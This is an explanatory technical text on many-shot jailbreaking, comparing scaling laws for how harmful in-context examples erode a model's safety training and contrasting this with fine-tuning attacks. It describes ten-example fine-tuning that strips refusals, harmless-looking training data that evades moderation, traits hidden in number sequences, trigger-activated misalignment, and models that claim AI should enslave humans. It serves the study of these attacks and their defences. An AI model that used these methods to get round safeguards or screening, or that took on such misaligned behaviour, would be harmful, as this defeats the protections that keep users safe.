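More examples usually strengthen the effect, but each one adds less than the one before. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of an unwanted answer followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the number of examples reduced it by the same proportion. The power law doesn't explain why the effect grows. One possible explanation is that part of the model averages signals from all the examples, so more examples outweigh the model's starting tendency. Another is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing.

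### The fitted law

After n examples, the law gives the negative log-likelihood as

L(n) = C × n^−α + K

L(n) is an average over many questions, and a lower value means the unwanted answer is more likely. C sets the starting height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. With α = 1, doubling the number of examples halves the part of L that lies above K, while with α = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples. K is the level that L approaches as examples accumulate. If K is zero, the probability of the answer approaches 100%. If K is 0.7, the probability approaches e^−0.7, or about 50%, and adding more examples will not raise it above that level.

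Subtracting K and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(L(n) − K) = ln C − α ln n

The line has a slope of −α and an intercept of ln C, which is its height at one example, where ln n is zero. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the answer is without examples. This is only approximate, because the formula has no value at zero examples.

Suppose the unwanted answer is a single token, with K = 0, C = 4 and α = 0.5.

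| Examples | L | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88% |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves L, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A steady trend in L can therefore look like a sudden change in behaviour. For one question, e^−L is exactly the probability. Over many questions, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than their ordinary average.

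When K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Reaching 78% takes (4 / 0.25)² = 256 examples. If the intercept C doubles to 8, it takes 32², or 1,024. If C stays at 4 and the exponent α halves to 0.25, it takes 16⁴, or 65,536. At 170 tokens per example, 1,024 examples come to about 174,000 tokens and would fit in many current context windows, while 65,536 come to about 11 million and would not. A defence that lowers the exponent is therefore much more effective than one that only raises the intercept.

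### Where the law holds

Anil and colleagues found power laws for all the behaviours they tested, including insults, answers to the personality questionnaires and replies to harmful requests. The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their very different content.

The researchers also tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including logic puzzles, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the right answer again followed a power law, and Anil and colleagues suggest that this is a general property of in-context learning. A base model has had no safety training, so the law can't be specific to how safety training fails. The similar curves are some evidence that harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, although different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

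The size of the exponent depends heavily on the kind of answer. For the harmful requests, the plotted values of L stay roughly between 400 and 560 as the number of examples rises from 1 to 64. Even a fall across that whole range would give an exponent of only about 0.08 if K were zero. For yes/no questions, the values span several powers of ten. The probability of a long answer depends on its exact wording, which examples of other answers do little to determine. An exponent measured on full-length replies therefore can't be compared with one measured on yes/no questions.

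The effect doesn't always keep growing. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* that examples made harmful output more likely on Llama models, but that the probability levelled off. They concluded that these models were safe even with very many examples. This plateau corresponds to a K well above zero in the formula. L can also keep falling while a model still refuses almost every request, as Kim and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B.

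### A version that starts at zero

An appendix to the paper by Anil and colleagues proposes a bounded power law, which does have a value without examples:

L(n) = C × (1 + n/n_c)^−α + K

At n = 0 this gives C + K. The new parameter, n_c, is roughly the number of examples needed before the decline becomes noticeable. With C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 16, L is 4 without examples, 3.6 with 4 examples, 2.8 with 16 and 1 with 240. When n is much larger than n_c, the curve is almost the same as an ordinary power law.

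The bounded law fit the psychopathy results well for four model sizes, even with few examples. Anil and colleagues warn that it may fit better simply because it has an extra adjustable parameter, and they consider the exact form of the law an open question. They also report no error bars, because they chose to use their computing budget for more datasets. A roughly straight line over a few hundred examples is weak evidence about what happens after thousands.

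### Larger models

Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of several models from the Claude 2.0 family, which differed in number of parameters but had all been trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer.

With C = 4 and K = 0, a model with an exponent of 0.5 gives the unwanted answer 37% of the time after 16 examples, while a model with an exponent of 1 gives it 78% of the time. The researchers worry that larger models may be more vulnerable for the same reason they are better at learning useful tasks from a prompt.

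Another analysis in the same paper complicates this result. It uses a formula with two terms, one for the number of examples n and one for the number of parameters N:

L(n, N) = C₁ × (1 + n/n_c)^−α + C₂ × (1 + N/N_c)^−β

Here β is the exponent for model size. A larger model has a smaller second term, which lowers the whole curve, but α is the same for every size. Under this formula, larger models therefore start from a better position but don't learn faster from each example. The formula fitted the results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. It didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questionnaire, so larger models seem to learn faster from examples on some tasks but not on others. All of these models came from one company, whose newest models at the time dated from 2023.

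### An attention head that averages the examples

Anil and colleagues also built a toy model to show how a power law could arise inside a language model. It assumes that a single attention head carries all the information from the examples to the final question. Suppose the prompt is "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red, sky:". Each example produces a signal, a list of numbers. Part of the signal is common to all the examples ("name the colour"), and part is specific to that example ("say red" for blood).

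The head computes a weighted average of the example signals and a starting signal, which comes from a token at the very beginning of every prompt. It gives each token a score, and the token's weight is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose every example has the score s and the starting token has the score s₀. Let c = e^(s₀ − s), the weight of the starting token relative to one example. Since the weights must add up to one, each example gets 1/(n + c) and the starting token gets c/(n + c). The head's output is then

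hₙ = c/(n + c) × v₀ + n/(n + c) × v̄ₙ

where v₀ is the starting signal and v̄ₙ is the plain average of the n example signals.

With c = 50, the starting signal counts for as much as 50 examples. Five examples together have 9% of the weight, 16 have 24% and 256 have 84%. With n examples, the starting signal has the remaining weight, c/(n + c), which equals (1 + n/c)^−1, the bounded power law with n_c = c and an exponent of 1.

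As n grows, the output approaches the signal v that the examples have in common. How fast it does so depends on how varied they are. If the examples are identical, each has exactly the signal v, and the only error comes from the starting signal:

hₙ − v = c/(n + c) × (v₀ − v)

When the number of examples n is large, the error is about c/n times a constant, so doubling n roughly halves the error.

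Varied examples add a second error, because each signal is v plus its own deviation and the deviations only partly cancel out. If the deviations are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ² and their average has variance σ²/n, so the typical size of this error is σ/√n. Halving it takes four times as many examples. For large n, this error is much bigger than the error from the starting signal, so the total error is of order 1/√n.

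If the rest of the model turns the head's output into a probability smoothly, a small error in the output changes the probability by a proportional amount. The probability then approaches its limit p∞ at the same rate as the output approaches v. As long as p∞ isn't zero, L approaches −ln p∞ at that rate too. This gives a power law with K = −ln p∞ and an exponent of 1 for identical examples or 0.5 for varied ones.

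Anil and colleagues changed the last step in the version of the paper published in December 2024. With varied examples, the deviations raise the probability in some prompts and lower it in others, so their direct effect cancels out when averaged over many random prompts. The remaining effect depends on the square of the deviation, so the average success rate approaches its limit as (1/√n)² = 1/n, although the output for a single prompt still has an error of order 1/√n. The revised toy model therefore predicts an exponent of 1 for average results in both cases.

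The output converges faster with identical examples, but on a different signal, so the speed doesn't make them more effective. Fifty copies of "banana: yellow" push the model towards saying "yellow", which doesn't help it name the colour of the sky. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that repeating one harmful example had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, while varied harmful examples had a large effect.

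Anil and colleagues did not test whether this mechanism operates in a real model. One difficulty is that the toy model predicts a fixed exponent, whereas the measured exponents vary with the task and the size of the model. Some of this variation could arise because the curve only reaches its final slope when n is much larger than c. With c = 50, the starting signal's weight falls with a slope of 0.09 at 5 examples and 0.84 at 256, so a line fitted to short prompts would give too low an exponent. A researcher could check the idea directly in an open model by measuring how much attention goes to the starting token as the prompt gets longer.

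The paper measures a model's internal state in one experiment. The researchers first found a direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes real user tags from real assistant tags. They then replaced the role tags in ordinary conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's representations of these words moved towards the correct sides of that distinction. Repetition in a prompt therefore gradually changes how a model represents the text, but this result doesn't show that the model averages signals or that averaging causes the power law.

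### Examples as evidence about the speaker

The Bayesian account starts from what a model learns in pretraining. The model has read text by many kinds of speaker, and at the start of a prompt it gives each kind a prior probability. An assistant that complies with everything has a low prior after safety training. Each example of compliance is more likely to come from such an assistant than from a cautious one, so it raises the odds:

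odds after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

Here r is the probability of an example if the assistant complies with everything, divided by its probability if the assistant is cautious. Suppose the prior odds that the assistant complies with everything are 1 to 1,000, and r is 2. The probability that it does is about 3% after 5 examples, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15. Each example doubles the odds, but most of the change in the model's prediction happens between 5 and 15 examples.

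*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that, within its framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it would therefore always leave some prompt that can bring it out. Anil and colleagues point out that the proof assumes that models carry out Bayesian inference on their prompts. The proof also shows only that such a prompt exists, not that a list of examples would work or that the prompt would fit in a real context window.

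Under the simple odds formula, reducing the prior would be a weak defence. With r = 2, it takes 10 examples to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and 30 for odds of 1 to a billion. Real models don't seem to change their predictions as abruptly as the formula predicts, so later work adapted it before fitting it to data.

### Fitting a Bayesian law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example. In the simplest case, with one target behaviour and one alternative, it is

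p(n) = w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

P⁺ is the probability of an example under the target behaviour, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternative. The weight w is the probability the model assigns to the target behaviour after n examples. The odds, w/(1 − w), are the prior odds multiplied by (P⁺/P⁻)^(kn). The factor k allows for examples that carry more or less evidence than one full Bayesian update.

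The researchers first tested the formula on small models they had trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random generators each produced an equal share of the text, so the researchers knew the true prior. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, and longer examples gave a higher k. Nobody can make the same check on a commercial model, because its true prior is unknown.

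They then compared the Bayesian formula with the two power laws and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve not based on any theory of learning. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the average measured probability; lower is better.

| Formula | Artificial text, all points used | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% of points | Seven real models, all points used |
|---|---|---|---|
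| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

When the researchers fitted the formulas to all the points, the errors were very similar. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning, and the bounded power law was worst, although it had fitted the full data slightly better than the ordinary power law. This supports the suspicion that the bounded power law's extra parameter helps it match known points without capturing the underlying pattern.

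The seven real models, from the Gemma and Llama families, had between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues filled the context window with examples from reasoning tests, personality questionnaires and HarmBench, but left out the last 10% of the window because many models got worse there. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and the table has no prediction test for these models, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Other researchers have compared in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training.

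The Bayesian parameters are easier to interpret than C and α. The researchers fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples its posterior probability still approached 1. A low prior has much the same effect as a high intercept, since both mean that more examples are needed.

### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

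If every example counted equally, the change from refusing to complying would be abrupt. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the model's belief would go from 10% to 90% while the number of examples less than doubled, whatever the strength of each example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* deals with this by discounting the evidence as it accumulates:

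ln(odds) = b + γ × n^(1−d)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and d is the discount. With d = 0, all examples count equally. With d = 0.5, doubling the total evidence takes four times as many examples. If b = −6, γ = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the probability of the target behaviour is 0.2% without examples, 5% after 25, 50% after 100 and 95% after 225.

The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. The researchers added it because earlier studies, including the one by Anil and colleagues, had found power laws. They therefore assumed that evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples, and their model doesn't explain why.

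The model's more distinctive prediction is about activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to a language model's internal state to encourage or suppress a trait. The paper treats steering as a change in the prior, so steering should add a constant to b and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. In the invented case above, steering that raised b from −6 to −3 would lower the halfway point from 100 examples to 25.

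The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personality questionnaires. In each one, the answer that fitted the trait was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. Steering shifted the learning curve left or right, much as the formula predicts. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on held-out data, and the predicted halfway points were almost as accurate. Results were similar with swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

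These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they hadn't used in the fit, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts behaviour with more examples than the fit included. The three models with reported fits had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. The formula also allows a trait only to be present or absent, and it fits average behaviour better than individual results.

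### Which curve do the data follow?

All these formulas can produce an S-shaped rise in probability, so observing that shape doesn't favour any of them. They differ more at the ends of the curve. The table below uses invented parameters, chosen so that all three curves pass through 37% at 16 examples and 78% at 256.

| Examples | Power law | Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues | Belief dynamics, with discount |
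|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 27% |
| 16 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 64 | 61% | 78% | 51% |
| 256 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 78% | 99.98% |

The power law has K = 0, so it keeps rising slowly towards 100%. The law of Arora and colleagues reaches its ceiling, P⁺, early and stays there. With belief dynamics, the chance that the model doesn't give the target answer shrinks much faster at the end than under a power law. The averaging head would behave most like a power law with K above zero, approaching a ceiling gradually. Other parameter values would change the numbers, but some of these differences in shape would remain.

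Anil and colleagues' results for harmful requests allow a rough check. The first two columns give the share of Claude 2.0's replies that were harmful when the requests were in the deception category. The other columns convert that share into the quantities in the formulas.

| Examples | Harmful replies | ln(odds) | −ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | −4.43 | 4.45 |
| 16 | 5.9% | −2.78 | 2.84 |
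| 32 | 18.4% | −1.49 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 36.7% | −0.54 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 205 | 72.7% | 0.98 | 0.32 |

Under belief dynamics with a discount between 0 and 1, each doubling of the examples should add more to the log odds than the one before. On Claude 2.0, the first four doublings added less each time, about 1.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The power law fits better. Each of those doublings multiplied −ln(share) by about 0.6 or 0.7, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.7. Extending that trend to 205 examples gives a share of 62%. The measured share is 73% in this experiment but 61% in the paper's test of defences, for the same category and number of examples, so the measured value at 205 examples is uncertain.

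The check isn't decisive, because the shares are averages over many requests. If some requests need 20 examples and others 200, the average will rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly on each one. A limit on how often the model ever complies would also flatten the log odds. And the share of harmful replies is a different quantity from L.

Better data would come from tracking each request separately, using one-token answers, and testing both very short and very long prompts. Abrupt changes on individual requests would favour the undiscounted Bayesian account, while gradual changes would favour accounts based on averaging or discounted evidence.

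Mixed examples would provide another test. Suppose a researcher lengthens a prompt while keeping two rhymed answers for every plain one. An averaging head would settle on a mixture of the two signals, so the chance of a rhyme should level off at an intermediate value. If the model instead infers whether the speaker always rhymes or never does, allowing for some slips, the chance should approach 100%, because the surplus of rhymes keeps growing. The chance could also level off in a Bayesian model, but only if the model included a third kind of speaker who rhymes about two-thirds of the time.

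## How does this differ from attacks that fine-tune the model?

Examples in a prompt have to overcome safety training that stays in the model's weights. A fine-tuning attack uses examples to change those weights, so the model later complies without any examples in front of it. Write θ for the weights. With n examples in the prompt, the probability of an answer a\* to a question q\* is

P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*; θ)

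After training on the same examples, it is

P(a\* | q\*; θ + Δθ)

where Δθ is the change in the weights. Training finds this change in small steps, which make the example answers more probable. The examples have disappeared from the prompt, and only their effect on the weights remains. Chen and colleagues argue that a many-shot prompt amounts to a temporary version of the same process. If so, results on fine-tuning would be a good guide to what prompts can do.

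### Fine-tuning attacks in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 different harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with the most harmful score.

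| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and both models they tested are now obsolete. The figures are therefore historical, but they show how little data it took to undo safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples.

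Results for Llama 2 allow a rough comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. With ten harmful examples in its prompt, the model complied with 50% or 58% of Wei and colleagues' requests, depending on the benchmark. Fine-tuning on ten examples produced a similar rate, but the requests and judges differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Fifteen examples were too many to fit in the prompt, while fine-tuning on 50 raised the rate to 80.3%.

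### Training data that looks harmless

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect what its customers upload, but in 2023 this offered little protection. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers, and the fine-tuning service's own screening stopped none of the examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harm score, so screening could already have been much better.

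Better screening would still have missed some attacks. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to as much as 87.3%, and none of the screening tools, including GPT-4, flagged them.

Customers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful worked against it.

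A provider can mix refusals into a customer's fine-tuning data to limit the damage. In one experiment, adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, but the model was still much less safe than before any fine-tuning.

### Services and open weights in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show that outside researchers could still fine-tune capable commercial models on bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and report a stronger effect on the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not released the weights of either model, so the training must have run on its own systems. The experiments show that OpenAI's service accepted this data at the time, but not how often it rejects harmful data or what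 checks it applies now.

Screening also faces a harder problem than disguised requests, because harmful training data can consist entirely of ordinary-looking numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers then trained another model on these sequences. The second model could also become misaligned, giving malicious or deceptive answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

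If a model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it without a provider's checks or approval. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* fine-tuned several recent open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1 32B, on insecure code or bad advice.

### The two routes compared

The table separates the two kinds of fine-tuning, because a provider has much more control when the weights stay on its own machines.

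| | Examples in a prompt | Fine-tuning through a service | Fine-tuning downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to send long prompts, usually an API | An account that allows fine-tuning | The weights and suitable hardware |
| Persistence | Until the examples leave the context window | As long as the provider hosts the altered copy | As long as anyone keeps the altered copy |
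| Cost per use | The model processes every example again for each request | One training run, then short prompts | One training run, then short prompts |
| Limits on data | The context window | The service's size limits and screening | Hardware and time |
| What the provider sees | The examples, with every request | The training data and later requests | Nothing |
| Reversibility | Remove the examples | Delete the copy and return to the original | Return to the original, but copies already shared remain |
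| Where a defence can act | The model's training, the prompt and the reply | The training data, the training run, tests of the new copy and the reply | The model's training before release |

The difference in cost grows with use because the model must process the examples in a prompt again for every question. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer only in verse and has 256 sample answers of about 270 tokens each, or about 70,000 tokens in total. If it puts them in the prompt, the model processes 70 million tokens of examples over 1,000 questions. Fine-tuning with five passes through the samples takes 350,000 tokens, once. If a training token costs ten times as much as a prompt token, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after 50 questions. Storing the model's work on the repeated prompt can reduce the cost, but the examples still take up space in the context window.

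Examples in a prompt affect only the conversation that contains them, while fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights that affects everyone who uses that copy, including people who know nothing about its training. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model to teach high-school students and assumes that its original safety training will survive. If it doesn't, the students may receive harmful answers on subjects unrelated to their lessons. The provider's other customers are unaffected, because the service keeps the altered copy separate from the original model.

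The provider also gets different evidence of an attack. A many-shot prompt contains its examples, so a filter can look for them each time. After fine-tuning, a harmful request may be a single sentence, and the provider has to detect the problem in the training data, the new model or its replies. Testing the new model can miss the problem if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that gives misaligned answers only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word.

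Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people prompt or fine-tune the model. It can only try to make the model resistant before release. Qi and colleagues mention training methods that make a model harder to retrain for harmful tasks, but at the time researchers had tried these only on smaller models.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but its effect can be written as a change to them. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the structure of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each layer, the output of attention goes to a second component, the MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W.

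Let a be the list of numbers that attention produces for a token when the examples are absent, and a + δ the list when they are present. With the examples, the MLP's first step gives

W(a + δ) = Wa + Wδ

Without the examples, the same result requires a weight change ΔW for which ΔW × a = Wδ. Many matrices would do, and the smallest is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of aᵀ, so ΔW is a matrix of rank one. This is a very restricted change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, two lists of 1,000 numbers determine all million entries of ΔW.

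Suppose the weight and attention's output are single numbers instead of lists. If the weight is 3 and the examples raise attention's output from 2 to 4, their product rises from 6 to 12. A weight of 6 would also give 12 with the original output of 2, so the examples have the same effect as adding 3 to the weight.

The full version also covers stacks of layers, where each layer needs an additional adjustment. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer. The model's outputs with a prompt matched those with altered weights and no prompt to within about one part in a million. The result is exact, but the model never performs the weight change it describes.

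Unlike the weight change made by fine-tuning, ΔW depends on the question. Suppose that, for another question, the same examples raise attention's output from 1 to 3. The result is then 9, and matching it without the examples requires a weight of 9 instead of 6. Fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every question. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate a prompt's effect with a single change fitted to up to 100 inputs. It also worked well on new inputs, but they tested it on a one-layer model that had learned only linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line rule to data.

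### Is the model learning from the examples?

The formula for ΔW holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a model before training. An untrained model can't learn anything useful from examples, but a prompt still has the same effect as a weight change, so the formula alone isn't evidence of learning.

Dherin and colleagues also show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the successive weight changes can be written as gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces a loss, a measure of error. They point out that any sequence of changes can be written this way. For instance, changing a weight w from 3 to 6 is one step of gradient descent on the loss −3w, but this loss was chosen to fit the step and measures nothing of interest. The description is informative only if the loss measures something like the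 model's error on the examples.

In one simplified case, it does. The model predicts y by multiplying x by a number ω, and the researchers choose the attention weights by hand. Reading n examples then has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the total squared error:

ω′ = ω − η × Σ(ωxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

The sum is over the examples, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x, every example is x = 1 with y = 2, ω starts at 0 and η is 0.1. Each example adds 0.2 to ω, so ω reaches the correct value of 2 after ten examples. After 20 examples ω is 4, and predictions are twice as large as they should be.

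This proves that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues also compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning in a trained transformer, again on linear regression. The weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning, and reduced the error in a similar way. The researchers consider an exact proof for more realistic models out of reach. Their experiments don't include a language model reading hundreds of harmful dialogues.

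### How a harmful request drifts

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the internal numbers, or activations, of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the final token. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They fitted these directions to harmful and harmless requests without examples, so the plot roughly shows which group the request resembles.

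The request's position moved from among the harmful requests with one example to among the harmless ones with 16, and the positions for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between them in order. The examples' effect inside the model therefore seems to grow with their number. This drift may mean that the model treats the request as less harmful, but activations at the final token also help determine the reply, so it could simply reflect a growing tendency to comply.

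Chen and colleagues report no comparison with harmless examples or other text of the same length, so some of the drift could come from having any long dialogue before the request. They also describe the drift as nearly linear, with each example adding a small, consistent shift. If the shifts were equal, the move from 8 to 16 examples would be eight times as long as the move from 1 to 2, but the order of the points can't show whether it is.

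A request's position on the plot also doesn't determine whether the model complies. Chen and colleagues say that 16 examples put the request entirely on the harmless side for both models and bypassed the refusal. But most HarmBench requests in the same paper failed on Qwen2.5 7B even with 32 examples, so the plotted request may have been easier than most.

### Does the proof show what it claims?

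Chen and colleagues go further than the drift. They claim to prove that processing harmful examples in a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning on them. Write Z for the activations of the request x. A proof would have to show that

Z(x with the examples; θ) ≈ Z(x alone; θ after a gradient step on the examples)

Their derivation instead starts by defining the shifted activations, Z\*, as the right-hand side:

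Z\*(x; θ) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) × Σ∇Lᵢ)

N is the number of examples, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for example i, which gives the direction of the training step. The paper then shows that a small step shifts the activations roughly in proportion to the step. This holds for any model whose activations vary smoothly with its weights. The derivation never uses the activations produced with the examples in the prompt, so it assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove.

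The paper also relies on the rank-one result from Dherin and colleagues, which guarantees that some weight change would reproduce the effect of the prompt, but not that training on the harmful answers would produce that change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is an approximation and leaves out some details of the models, but their central claim is that training would produce this change, and they haven't shown it.

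The factor 1/N causes a separate problem. It turns the sum of the gradients into an average, and an average doesn't grow just because it includes more examples. In the case where each example adds 0.2 to ω, the two versions give very different results:

| Examples | Total change with a sum | Total change with an average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

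Real examples differ from one another, so their gradients do too. Averaging the gradients reduces the random variation and makes the direction of the step more reliable. But it doesn't change the expected movement in the direction the examples share, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the request drifts further with 16 examples than with one.

The paper's formula for actual fine-tuning uses a sum. Using a sum for prompts too would make the effect grow with the number of examples, but each example would add the same amount, whereas the measured benefit of each additional example usually shrinks. The total step would also become too large for the approximation to hold. A growth factor that levels off would fit better, such as n/(n + c), the weight given to the examples in the attention-head model. Chen and colleagues would need to explain where such a factor comes from.

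A single gradient step also can't explain why the order of the examples can matter. The step uses a sum or average over the examples, which is the same in any order, but reordering them can change a model's answers, as it did when GPT-3 classified film reviews. Order could matter if each example had its own step, but the paper's formula for activations doesn't take separate steps.

None of this shows that the equivalence is false. Researchers could test it on an open model by comparing the shift caused by a prompt with the shift caused by a real training step on the same examples. They would also need to repeat the comparison with training steps on unrelated data, to check that any match isn't a general effect of training. The defence that Chen and colleagues derive from their theory is weaker evidence for the equivalence, because it could work for other reasons.

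### The same text in a prompt and in the weights

If reading text in a prompt were equivalent to training on it, a model should draw the same conclusions either way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts and nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

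One dataset describes fictional celebrities. The training text might say that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", always with her name first. The test gives the description and asks the model to choose the right name from four options. The model answered nearly every question correctly when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

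The fine-tuned model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the question, it chose names that had come after a description in its training text. These names belonged to other celebrities in the dataset, whose facts appeared in both orders. The score therefore reflects this habit as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

Prompts also worked better than fine-tuning for simple logical deductions, but their advantage was smaller for reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. When the model had to work out the properties of a category from a single fact about it, prompts hardly helped. The two methods didn't always use the same amount of text, because the model did worse with longer inputs and the researchers therefore included only an eighth of the documents in the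 prompt for the largest datasets.

Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the text and added them to the training data. On the celebrity questions, accuracy came close to the level reached with the text in the prompt. The weights could evidently store the reversed facts, but the model didn't learn them from training on the original sentences alone.

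The difference may arise because ΔW, the implied weight change, depends on the question. When the text and the question are both in the prompt, attention can find the film title and use the name beside it. Fine-tuning changes the weights before anyone asks the question, and it mainly makes the training sentences more likely in the order they were written.

These results suggest that reading N examples is not strictly equivalent to training on them. They don't contradict Dherin and colleagues, who describe a weight change that differs for each question. The results also concern factual inference in one model, so they don't show whether compliance would generalise more widely when learned from a prompt or from training. Neither method always generalises better, since training did better on follow-up questions in the experiments by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

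### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained security flaws but no comments or explanations. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before training. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

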